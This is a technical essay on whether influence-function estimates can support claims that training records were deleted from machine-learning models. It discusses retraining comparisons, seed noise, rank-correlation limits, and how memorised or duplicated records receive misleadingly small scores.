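Output scales differ between models, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Logistic regression with weight decay has a single minimum, and all five differences vanish. In the deep networks, the three gaps account for nearly all of the mismatch. The transformer is the least favourable case for the estimate, with a linearization error about a sixth as large as its proximity gap. It is also the only language model in the set and trained for only 10 passes over the data.

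Bae and colleagues also asked whether influence estimates predict changes in test loss. These are the correlations for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF | PBRF, ranks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
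| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The first three columns are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the predicted and actual changes follow a straight line. The last column is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the changes. For LeNet the two measures differ sharply, probably because a few records with large effects raise the Pearson correlation.

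The contrast between retraining and the PBRF is convincing, but the exact retraining figures aren't reliable. With 20 points, a correlation beyond ±0.44 occurs by chance about one time in twenty. The appendix also lists −0.10, not −0.55, for what appears to be the same perceptron and cold start. The safest conclusion is that the estimates had no reliable relation to cold-start retraining, rather than a negative one.

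The cold start reused the original initial weights and batch order, which removes most of the randomness between runs and should have helped the estimate. But it trained for 50% more passes than the original model, to match the extra training in the later steps of the chain. A company that retrained with its usual procedure would stop earlier, so its model might differ less from the estimate than these results suggest.

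All of this concerns single deletions. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of a perceptron's training data, the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew. The two-basin loss shows how the linearization error can grow. Suppose the forget set holds three records that each contribute −0.2θ. Without them the loss tilts so steeply that the right-hand basin disappears, and cold and warm starts both end at −1.19, while the influence estimate is 0.784. The warm-start gap is zero, and with little damping almost all the error comes from linearization. A deletion request that covers many records can therefore make the estimate differ even from warm-start retraining, as can a request whose records have near-copies elsewhere in the data.

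Other changes had smaller or mixed effects. Wider networks had less linearization error, as expected, since they behave more like linear models. Longer training narrowed the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced every part of the mismatch. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) explains why damping reduces linearization error. A strong penalty keeps the weights where a linear approximation to the network is accurate. An estimate can therefore agree better with the PBRF simply because the PBRF has moved closer to the original model.

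### Do the estimates answer another question correctly?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence estimates are accurate approximations of a different quantity from the one people assume, rather than fragile. Their evidence supports this for single deletions from small networks, and has also changed how researchers test influence methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original influence functions perform poorly in practice, and presents the PBRF as a classical way to avoid their unrealistic assumptions.

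However, the agreement is less surprising than the correlations make it seem, because the PBRF has the same starting point and damping as the estimate, and both treat the unconverged model as optimal. The comparison therefore tests only whether one record is a small enough change for a linear approximation and whether the solver works. Those are useful to know, but they aren't evidence that the PBRF resembles a retrained model.

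Solver error may be larger than Bae and colleagues measured. Wang and colleagues improved only the solver and, across many settings, reached a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the average results of retraining on random subsets. If solver error were negligible, a better solver should have made little difference. Bae and colleagues may have missed some of the error because they compared LiSSA with a linearised PBRF that they had also computed with limited training. Both calculations may have stopped before resolving the low-curvature directions on which good estimates depend.

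Large language models raise the same difficulty. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against the PBRF on a model with 810 million weights, because retraining it would have taken too much computation. The test therefore showed only that EK-FAC and LiSSA were comparably accurate at predicting the PBRF, which the researchers had to approximate at that size. They leave open how well the PBRF captures training, and they expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits or a large-scale reorganisation of what the network has learned. If a deleted record helped to trigger such an event, an estimate computed only near the final weights would probably miss that influence.

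*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) gives a different explanation. It examines five problematic assumptions and finds that most can be dealt with, but that one sets a firm limit. Models trained with and without the record diverge as training continues, so an influence estimate becomes less predictive over time, even if training involves no randomness. Experiments on the language model BERT and the image classifier ResNet illustrate the effect. This is consistent with the large warm-start gaps, and it means that controlling for random seeds will not fix the estimate.

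Retraining yields a range of models, and influence functions are best defended as predictions of how that range shifts rather than of any single retrained model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They start with unrolled differentiation, which follows a training run step by step to compute how a small change in one record's weight would affect the model's final weights. They prove that this derivative approaches the influence function as training continues, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof allows for multiple minima but requires step sizes that shrink suitably and runs that settle quickly into local minima. In a small regression task, the two calculations had a correlation of about 90%.

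They infer that shifting each of many trained models by its own influence estimate gives approximate samples from the retraining reference. On this view, the poor correlations for single deletions are mostly noise, because removing one record barely moves the distribution and comparing two individual runs mainly measures how much runs vary. This is a fair criticism of the cold-start correlations above.

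The two-basin loss shows that this approach can still miss changes in which basin a run reaches. Suppose the starting weight is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. On the full data, 55% of runs end in the right-hand basin, but only 45% do without the record. Shifting each original model by its own influence estimate leaves 55% on the right, because no shift is large enough to cross the hump. Retraining lowers the average weight by 0.30, while the shifts lower it by only 0.10. The other 0.20 comes from runs that start near the hump and end in a different basin when the record is removed.

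A smaller deletion would not fix this, because the number of runs that switch falls only in proportion to the shift. The theorem differentiates along one run at a time and does not account for the switches. In a large network, switches in different directions may largely cancel, which would explain why averages over many runs are easier to predict than single runs. No theorem guarantees this cancellation, so it has to be measured for each model.

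In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues return to the original question of what retraining would produce. They call the connection between influence functions and retraining "tenuous" for neural networks. One reason is that the formula uses only the final weights, so it cannot account for whether a record appeared early or late in training. Their method, SOURCE, uses six saved copies of the model from different points in training, and it predicted the effects of removing groups of records better than existing methods. Bae was also the lead author of the PBRF paper, so that paper's defence of influence estimates evidently did not settle how to predict retraining.

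### Mislabelled records and deletion claims

The PBRF is good enough for finding wrong labels. Bae and colleagues took a tenth of MNIST, gave random labels to 10% of those images, and ranked the images by self-influence, the estimated effect of removing an image on the model's loss for that image. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking would find more than 80% of the wrong labels, while checking 20% of the images at random would find about 20%. Influence estimates also clearly outperformed random checking.

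This task only requires putting the images in a useful order. A mislabelled image tends to conflict with similar images that have correct labels, and that conflict shows up in the neighbourhood of the trained weights. The person then looks at each image before changing anything, so a bad prediction wastes only a few seconds. Success at this task is not evidence that the estimates predict retraining accurately, and Bae, Lin and colleagues warn that the link between the two is often unclear. Repairing a model can also be a local task. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* reports that a few further training steps on influential examples can correct a model's mistakes, which again requires no prediction about a model trained from scratch.

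A deletion claim concerns a model that never learned from the record, whereas the PBRF penalises departures from the model that did. Suppose a company could compute the PBRF exactly and released the resulting model. Its optimisation would have started from weights already shaped by the record. One penalty would have kept the new weights close to those, and another would have kept the predictions close to the old ones, including the prediction on the deleted record. In the two-basin example with λ = 1, a proximal update of this kind gives 0.982, while retraining gives −1.047. If the model had memorised a patient's record perfectly, the company would release the same model as before. An influence estimate of zero would then be correct for the PBRF, but retraining without the record could still produce a different model.

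Training a model in several stages makes it still harder to infer deletion from the final weights alone. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied methods that update the model using only gradients from the forget set. They trained language models of 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders, then used identical procedures to unlearn one of the datasets. The change in accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. They also proved that two linear models with more weights than records move apart exponentially as gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, continues, so the models cannot both stay close to a single retrained model.

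The result does not cover influence estimates, because they also use the retain set, through the Hessian. The result is also less severe if each model is compared with its own reference, retrained with the stages in the original order. But a company would then need to know that order and account for it in the update. The standard influence formula has no term for the order, because it treats all the records as parts of one average loss.

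## Checking influence estimates against retrained models

To check an influence estimate, a researcher chooses some training records, predicts how the model's output would change without them, retrains the model without them, and compares the predicted change with the actual one. Researchers using this procedure have reached opposite conclusions about whether the estimates are accurate. The result depends on whether retraining starts from scratch or from the trained model's weights, how many random seeds are used, how many records are removed at a time and which ones, and whether the researcher compares the ranking of the changes or their size.

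### The fragility experiments

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) reported the best-known negative result in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, because networks for it are small enough that the exact Hessian can be computed. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, using all the records at every step, and chose the test flower with the highest loss. They then removed influential training records one at a time and compared the predicted and actual changes using Spearman rank correlation.

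For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 to 50 units. Adding layers also lowered it, with a considerable drop by eight layers. Replacing the exact Hessian with a sampled estimate made only a marginal difference, so the solver was not the main problem. Basu and colleagues partly blame curvature, because the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, as did the mismatch between the predicted and actual changes in the weights.

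Basu and colleagues measured the "actual" changes in these tests from a warm start, continuing from the trained weights for 7,500 steps, so the Iris figures are not direct evidence about a model that never saw the record. They defend this shortcut by reporting that retraining from scratch gave similar weights and correlations, but Bae, Ng and colleagues later measured large gaps between the two kinds of retraining in deep networks. The warm start may also explain part of the fall to 0.508. Without weight decay, a classifier that already labels every record correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights. Its training then never converges, so another 7,500 steps change the model even if no record is removed.

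The next test used a tenth of MNIST and the 2,600-weight convolutional network on which Koh and Liang had reported success. With weight decay, the estimates did well for the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence, but much worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile. Even for the top-ranked images, the correlation ranged from 0.92 to 0.38 depending on the test image. The drop for lower-ranked images matters for deletion because people ask to have their own records removed, whether or not those records have much influence on any test input.

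Basu and colleagues tested larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They removed the 40 top-ranked training images one at a time, again retraining from a warm start. The table gives Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss ("hardest") and for one with the median loss. Training used weight decay except where noted.

| Network | MNIST, hardest | MNIST, median | MNIST, hardest, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, hardest | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, hardest, no weight decay |
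|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

With 40 images, a correlation below about 0.31 is hard to distinguish from zero. Chance could explain many of the differences among the deeper networks, but it is not a plausible explanation for the gap between the small network and ResNet-50 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, VGG13 and ResNet-18 scored higher without weight decay, so regularisation did not consistently improve the estimates.

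The estimates matched retraining less well on harder data. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation over several test images was 0.11. Removing groups of records did not help much, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 to 0.21 for the same network on MNIST.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, Basu and colleagues removed 50 top-ranked training images one at a time for two test images, training for two more passes after each removal. The correlations between estimated and measured effects were below 0.15. They then ran two more passes with no image removed, and the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. They accept that changes of this size can hide the effect of removing a single image, so the ImageNet correlations are weak evidence against the estimate.

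### Did the estimate fail, or the test?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, ran the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found that width and depth had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy of influence estimates. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with the network, as Basu and colleagues had found, but accuracy did not fall. Epifano and colleagues attribute the earlier trend to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

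However, Epifano and colleagues did not repeat the experiment exactly, because they retrained only the last layer of each network and computed influence only for that layer's weights. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer of a classifier is a form of logistic regression, whose loss has no separate basins. This removes most of the difficulty that extra width and depth would add, so it is not surprising that size made no difference. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they found, like Basu and colleagues, that accuracy fell sharply as networks grew.

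Two of their other objections are stronger. They tracked the test loss during warm-start retraining, and it settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST model had left its original minimum. They also found a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 in two very different cases. The estimates matched the actual changes apart from scale in an Iris network but deviated significantly from them in an MNIST network.

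Epifano and colleagues conclude that, because the validation is so flawed, there is no evidence that influence functions give inaccurate explanations. That is a reasonable argument against abandoning the method. But a company that relies on an estimate to support a deletion claim needs evidence that the estimate is accurate, and flawed tests can't provide that either.

### Noise between training runs

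Removing one record from n changes the training loss by a term of size 1/n. Epifano and colleagues point out that this is 1/150 for Iris but about 1/60,000 for MNIST. The variation between random seeds doesn't shrink in the same way.

Suppose deleting a record raises the loss on a test input by 0.01 on average, and the same loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between one run with the record and one without it then has a standard deviation of 0.14, or fourteen times the effect. Averaging R runs on each side divides this standard deviation by √R, so reducing it to half the effect requires 800 runs on each side.

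Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried this kind of averaging on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of single deletions was close to zero when they compared individual runs, but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. This is good evidence that single deletions have a measurable effect, but less direct evidence for influence functions, because the predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which takes more compute.

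Averaging over training runs can hide part of a deletion's effect. In a one-dimensional regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a record whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. They also ranked random groups of records by how much removing them changed the average output, and again by how much it changed the output's whole distribution. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 47% of their groups on the concrete data and 54% on MNIST. A retraining claim concerns the whole distribution, so an estimate could pass a test on averages and still miss some of what a deletion changes.

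Seeds affect the influence estimates as well as the retrained models. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a network on part of MNIST twice, changing only the order of two images from the same class. One of these images received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. A company that computes a low score from one run might therefore get a high one from another run on the same data.

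Panda and colleagues also show why the average effect of removing a record is a poor summary of its influence. Removing one record might always raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effects are equal, but a single retraining run will probably reveal only the first. Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how well someone could tell, from a chosen output, whether training had included the record. They argue that after many training steps, telling the two cases apart is like distinguishing two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie μ standard deviations apart. At μ = 1, a test that wrongly flags 5% of the models trained without the record would correctly flag 26% of those trained with it.

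This definition compares distributions, so it is closer to a deletion claim than an average change in loss is. But measuring μ directly takes hundreds of retraining runs. The faster method estimates μ from a single run, and only for the chosen output, so a low value is still a prediction of what retraining would show.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many records at once produces a larger effect, which is easier to detect above the noise. The standard test of this kind is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. The tester draws M random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training data, each containing the same fraction of the records, and trains a model on each. Let f(t, Sⱼ) be the output on a test input t of the model trained on Sⱼ, and let τᵢ(t) be the attribution method's score for record i. The method's prediction for a subset is the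 sum of its records' scores:

g(t, Sⱼ) = Σ τᵢ(t), summed over the records i in Sⱼ.

The LDS for t is the Spearman correlation, across the M subsets, between g(t, Sⱼ) and f(t, Sⱼ). The tester then averages the LDS over many test inputs. In their work on SOURCE, Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets, trained models on each with several seeds, and averaged over as many as 2,000 test inputs.

The score is fairly repeatable. *dattri* (2024), a paper on a software library for data attribution, reports LDS results for five training seeds and for five independent draws of the subsets. The error bars were small except for methods that scored close to zero. A repeatable score can still be biased, though, and seed noise pulls the score towards zero however many subsets the tester draws.

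Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out the size of this bias. Let λ be the variance of the output between seeds, divided by the variance of its expected value between subsets. If the tester averages R seeds per subset and the true correlation is ρ, the measured correlation tends to

ρ / √(1 + λ/R).

The formula is for the Pearson correlation, but the Spearman value is nearly the same in their tests. They estimated λ for an image classifier and two language models. Setting ρ = 1 gives the highest score that a perfect method could expect:

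| Data and network | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A good method might therefore score 0.4 on CIFAR-10 with one seed because the test is noisy. Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the seed variance and subtracting its contribution, which requires only two seeds per subset. They can also predict the result of a five-seed test with two to five times fewer retraining runs.

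Noise is a far bigger problem for single deletions. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 records whose effects are independent and add up. The output's variance between random half-size subsets is 12,500 times its variance between single deletions. A λ of 3.43 for half-size subsets would become about 43,000 for single deletions, and a perfect method would score about 0.005 with one seed. Real effects are neither independent nor additive, but the calculation suggests why we learn so little from one-seed tests of single deletions.

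The LDS reduces this noise by dropping a random half of the data, which is a much larger change than removing one person's records, as in a typical request. Those records are also not a random sample, and may include ten near-identical photographs. A random half-size subset omits all ten only about once in a thousand draws, so a test with 100 subsets will probably never measure the effect of removing them all. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, make the related criticism that summed scores ignore interactions between records and can over-count near-duplicates.

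Tests on random deletions can also underestimate an estimate's error on less favourable forget sets. In their analysis of logistic regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins compare the average gap between the influence estimate and the more accurate Newton step with the largest gap over all forget sets of the same size. With 100 weights and 1,000 deleted records, the largest gap is about three times the average, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

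Some researchers, including Tailor and colleagues, instead test a method by removing the records it ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction changes. This is a sensible way to check whether the method finds influential data, but it does not check the low scores, which a company would cite as evidence that particular records have negligible influence.

### Why a perfect rank correlation gives no upper bound

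Rank correlation depends on the order of the predictions, not their size, so it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of them, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out.

Suppose a company estimates how much the loss on each of four records would rise if it retrained its model without that record. The table compares its estimates with two possible sets of retraining results.

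| Record | Estimated rise | Actual rise, case 1 | Actual rise, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.003 | 0.003 | 3.5 |

The Spearman correlation is 1 in both cases. So is the Pearson correlation, because each number in case 2 is the estimate multiplied by 1,000, with 0.5 added. But in case 2, retraining without record A would raise its loss by 0.5, even though its estimated influence is zero. If the loss is the usual negative log probability, the model's probability for A's correct label would fall from, for example, 90% to 55%. Multiplying every number in case 2 by another thousand would leave both correlations at 1, so a perfect correlation puts no limit on how much influence remains.

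Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that the size of the changes predicted with approximate Hessians is often wrong by a large factor. To correct this, they rescaled their EK-FAC estimates using products with the true Hessian, which required no retraining. The correction did not change the ordinary LDS, but the predicted distributions looked reasonable only after it was applied.

The problem appears even in logistic regression, where there is no seed noise. In their paper on rescaled influence functions, Rubinstein and Hopkins tested logistic regression on image, e-mail and audio data. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training records, both at random and in groups of similar records. The standard estimate typically understated the resulting change, while the leverage-corrected estimate stayed close to the retrained result. The standard estimate no longer fell short when regularisation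 was strong.

They also added a picture of a car with the label "truck" to the training data and predicted the effect of removing it. The standard estimate was again too low. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a deletion claim because they make the remaining influence look smaller than it is. The leverage correction fixes one cause of the error in models like these, but it can't predict whether a deep network retrained from scratch would end in a different basin.

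A better test would report the size of the errors, especially the largest, and how often the estimate was too low. Suppose a tester makes 100 random deletions and every error is below 0.01. The tester can then be 95% confident that at most 3% of deletions drawn in the same way would have an error of 0.01 or more. This upper bound applies only to one output and to random deletions, not to the forget set in a particular request.

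Establishing the bound also takes many training runs. If the output varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, averaging over 800 runs would still leave an uncertainty of 0.005 in each measured change. The whole test would take 80,800 runs, with 800 for each of the 100 deletions and 800 on the full data. Measuring the error for the actual forget set would take only 1,600 runs, but half of them would produce models trained without the forget set, and the company could release one of those instead.

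## Reading a near-zero influence score

Few companies will pay for 1,600 training runs to settle one deletion request. It is cheaper to check the influence score, which is the influence estimate for one record and one output of the model. But a record can have a score close to zero and still leave a trace to remove, even in a model with a single weight and a convex loss, meaning one that never curves downward and so has no separate basins.

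### Scores for records the model never saw

Hong and colleagues note that the score uses only gradients and curvature at the final weights. One can therefore compute it for any record of the right format, whether or not the model trained on it. Dixon and colleagues rely on this to score candidate examples by how a finished language model would change if those examples received more weight. The score describes a hypothetical reweighting of the data, and its formula does not include the model's actual training history.

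A record can have a large influence score without having been in the training data. Suppose a model fits a single number to 1, 2 and 3 by squared loss, so the best fit is 2. The number 10 is not in the data, but its gradient is 2 − 10 = −8, and the influence formula predicts that deleting it would move the fit by −8/3, to −0.67. With the sign reversed, the same figure predicts that adding the 10 would move the fit to 4.67, while the true value is 4. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) notes that an estimate that understates the effect of deletions tends to overstate the effect of additions. Conversely, a record the model trained on can score zero. If the data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the best fit is 4, so the record 4 has a gradient of zero and therefore a score of zero.

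Successfully deleting a record doesn't bring its score down to zero either. If a model estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the predicted change from deleting the 10 is −1.5. After retraining without the 10, the same formula gives −2.67, because the new model fits the 10 worse than the old one did. If a company recomputes the score after unlearning and gets a value close to zero, this may only mean that the new model still fits the record well. A retrained model would also fit a typical record well, but if the record is unusual, a good fit is a reason to suspect that the record still shapes the model.

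The score also depends on the choice of test input. A patient's record may have a large effect on the model's output for that patient but no effect on its output for another person. A search for influence should therefore start with the record's self-influence. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) defines memorisation as self-influence.

### Why memorised records have small gradients

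Let p be the probability that a classifier gives to a record's correct label, and let m = log(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds of that label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is

L = −log p = log(1 + e^−m).

Its derivative in m is −e^−m/(1 + e^−m), which equals −(1 − p). By the chain rule,

∇L = −(1 − p) ∇m.

The factor 1 − p is 0.5 when the model is guessing between two labels and 0.001 when p = 0.999, so the better a model learns a record, the smaller its gradient. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls this the low-loss penalty, because gradient-based methods consistently rate confidently predicted records as uninfluential. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the same identity and avoids the factor by taking gradients of the log-odds instead. When the test input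 is the record itself, the factor enters twice, and at p = 0.999 the two factors together multiply the score by one millionth.

Dividing by the curvature can partly offset a small gradient. Suppose only one patient's record contains a rare diagnosis code, and a logistic regression has a weight w for that code alone, so its predicted probability is p = 1/(1 + e^−w). Training starts at w = 0, where p = 0.5, and stops at w = 6.9, where p = 0.999. The gradient is then −0.001 and the curvature is p(1 − p) = 0.000999. Without damping, the predicted change in w from deleting the record is −0.001/0.000999, or about −1.0. The small factor 1 − p cancels because it appears in both the gradient and the curvature.

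Damping of 0.01 prevents the cancellation by raising the denominator to 0.010999, which shrinks the predicted change to −0.09. Retraining without the record would leave this weight at its starting value, so the true change is −6.9.

That calculation treats the patient's record as the whole dataset. In a dataset of 1,000 records, averaging the loss divides both the gradient and the curvature by 1,000 but leaves the damping as it was:

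| Damping | Predicted change in w, only record | Predicted change in w, one of 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.0001 | −0.91 | −0.0099 |
| 0.001 | −0.50 | −0.0010 |
| 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.0001 |
| Retraining | −6.9 | −6.9 |

The model is 99.9% confident about this patient, but a model retrained without the record would be only 50% confident. A reader who saw only the influence score of −0.0001 would probably conclude that the record was irrelevant.

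Even the undamped estimate is far too small. Training stopped before reaching a minimum, since a larger w would always lower the loss a little more, and the curvature at w = 6.9 poorly approximates the curvature nearer zero. The leverage correction can't fix the estimate, because this record supplies all of the curvature, so its leverage is 1 and the correction divides by zero. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that a Newton step lands close to a minimum if the retain set's loss curves strongly enough near that step, but here the retain set's loss has no curvature in w. With damping of 0.01, the correction can be computed but barely helps. When the record is the whole dataset, its apparent leverage is 0.09, and the correction only changes the estimate from −0.091 to −0.100.

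Influence calculations often need damping. Basu and colleagues had to add 0.001 for a small network trained without weight decay, because its Hessian had no inverse. The survey describes the damping value as hard to tune, since there may be no true answer to tune it against, and warns that too small a value can make the calculation diverge. Some damping also goes unreported. Wang and colleagues show that stopping an iterative solver after J steps of size α has roughly the effect of adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, so a company could truthfully report λ = 0 and still have hidden the record's influence. If the patient's record is the whole dataset, a solver that takes 100 steps of size 1 with no explicit damping returns −0.095, about the same as damping of 0.01.

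A small final gradient also doesn't show how the weight reached its value. In the logistic example, the patient's record alone moved w from 0 to 6.9, and its gradient started at size 0.5, 500 times the final one. The survey therefore separates methods that use only the final weights from those that follow training. TracIn follows training. At each step that used a record, it multiplies the record's gradient by the test input's gradient, then adds up the results. It may detect a record that looks uninfluential at the end, if the company saved the intermediate weights. But two identical records can get TracIn scores that differ by several orders of magnitude, because they usually fall in different batches. A variant that scores every record at each saved checkpoint removes that discrepancy.

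A small gradient is not evidence of memorisation. A classifier may give an ordinary photograph of a cat p = 0.999 whether or not it trained on that photograph. The patient example can have an equally small gradient, even though deleting it changes a prediction from near certainty to a guess.

### Duplicates mask one another

Suppose ten records all have the target value 1. A model fits one weight w to them by squared loss, with a ridge penalty that discourages large weights, so it minimises

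10 · ½(w − 1)² + ½ · 0.1 · w².

The best fit is 10/10.1 = 0.990. Deleting one copy lowers it to 9/9.1 = 0.989, a fall of 0.0011. Deleting all ten leaves only the penalty, so the fit falls by 0.990 to 0. The first-order estimate for each copy is 0.00098, which is close to the actual fall for a single deletion, but the ten estimates add up to only 0.0098.

| Copies deleted | Sum of first-order estimates | Sum of leverage-corrected estimates | Actual fall in w |
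|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 0.0049 | 0.0054 | 0.0097 |
| 9 | 0.0088 | 0.0098 | 0.0810 |
| 10 | 0.0098 | 0.0109 | 0.9901 |

Each copy has a low score because the other nine would keep the weight almost unchanged if it were deleted. The first-order estimate uses the full curvature, 10.1, no matter how many copies are deleted. A Newton step on the retain set uses only the remaining curvature, which is 0.1 after all ten are deleted, and is exact here. Correcting each score for that copy's own leverage barely helps. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their corrected estimates stay close to the Newton step when the gradients and curvature of different records overlap little, but identical records overlap completely.

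This model is convex, its training is exact and it has no random seed. A low score can therefore deserve distrust even when the model is convex.

The error can also build up unnoticed. Ten people might each submit one of the ten copies and later ask, in separate months, for its deletion. Each time, the company computes a score of about 0.001 and doesn't retrain the model. Each decision looks defensible by itself, but after the tenth request the model is still at 0.990, where retraining would give 0. In the table, the tenth deletion accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total change. The survey reports the same pattern within common kinds of data, where each further deletion from a group tends to have a larger effect than the one before.

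Koh and colleagues measured the error in influence estimates for groups of training records, using real data. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including hospital readmissions, e-mail and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training records. Most groups contained records chosen for their similarity, for example in features or gradients, because the effect of removing similar records together should be hardest to predict. The estimated and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The estimates usually understated the actual effect, except for some groups whose removal was predicted to reduce the test loss.

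Koh and colleagues suggest that the estimated influence of a group of training examples could serve as an approximate lower bound on the group's actual effect. A lower bound can help show that the group matters, but a claim that it no longer shapes the model needs an upper bound.

Their theory does supply an upper bound in one case, the rise in total loss on the deleted records themselves. Let s be the largest curvature of the data divided by the strength of the ridge penalty. Apart from terms that vanish for squared loss, the actual rise is at most

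1 + 3s/2 + s²/2

times the estimated rise. In the ten-copy example s is 100, so the factor is 5,151. The estimated rise is 0.00097 and the actual rise is 5.0, which reaches the bound. A bound this loose turns a near-zero estimate into almost no information, although stronger regularisation would tighten it. In the experiments on real data, s was also large, and the estimates did much better than the theory could promise.

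No such factor exists in general for predictions on other inputs. Koh and colleagues show that a group's estimated effect on a test prediction can be zero while the Newton step predicts a large change, and they construct groups for which the two predictions have opposite signs. The underestimate is worst when few remaining records resemble the deleted ones, as happens when a request covers every copy of something. Yu and colleagues find a related problem with paraphrases in language models, where attribution gets worse as more documents state the same fact.

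### The same weights from two histories

A more accurate calculation would fix some of these errors. A Newton step corrects the score for the ten copies, and less damping partly corrects it for the patient's record. But Thudi and colleagues raise an objection that applies even to a perfect calculation. They argue that training with a record and training without it can lead to the same weights. If so, any score that depends only on the weights, a fixed retain set and the record must be the same for both models, and no threshold on the score can show which one learned from the record. Thudi and colleagues therefore hold that a deletion claim has to concern the training procedure.

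Thudi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a castle made of borrowed toy bricks. Two friends have lent the builder identical bricks, one of which is still unused. When the first friend wants a brick back, the builder could return the unused one and leave the castle alone. They ask whether a company with two identical records may likewise do nothing when it has to forget one of them. In the ten-copy model, doing nothing is nearly right when one copy must be deleted, with an error of 0.0011, but badly wrong when all ten must be. The weights are 0.990 in both cases, so whether the company can do nothing depends on what it has promised to remove.

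Requiring only that retraining without the record could have produced exactly these weights is a weak standard. Retraining might produce them once in a billion runs while training on the full data produces them routinely, and an observer who knew this would have strong evidence that the record was used in training. (ε, δ)-unlearning avoids the problem because it compares those two probabilities.

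*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* accepts that definitions based on a retrained model generally can't be audited. It instead proposes a condition of statistical independence on the model's outputs, which can be tested with data. This condition is easier to check, but it recovers a guarantee about retraining only when combined with a separate condition on how useful the model remains.

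### Using low scores to set priorities

Defenders of influence scores can accept all of this and still argue that a score can be useful without proving anything. For example, a company with a thousand requests and only enough computing time to study fifty could use the scores to choose which fifty.

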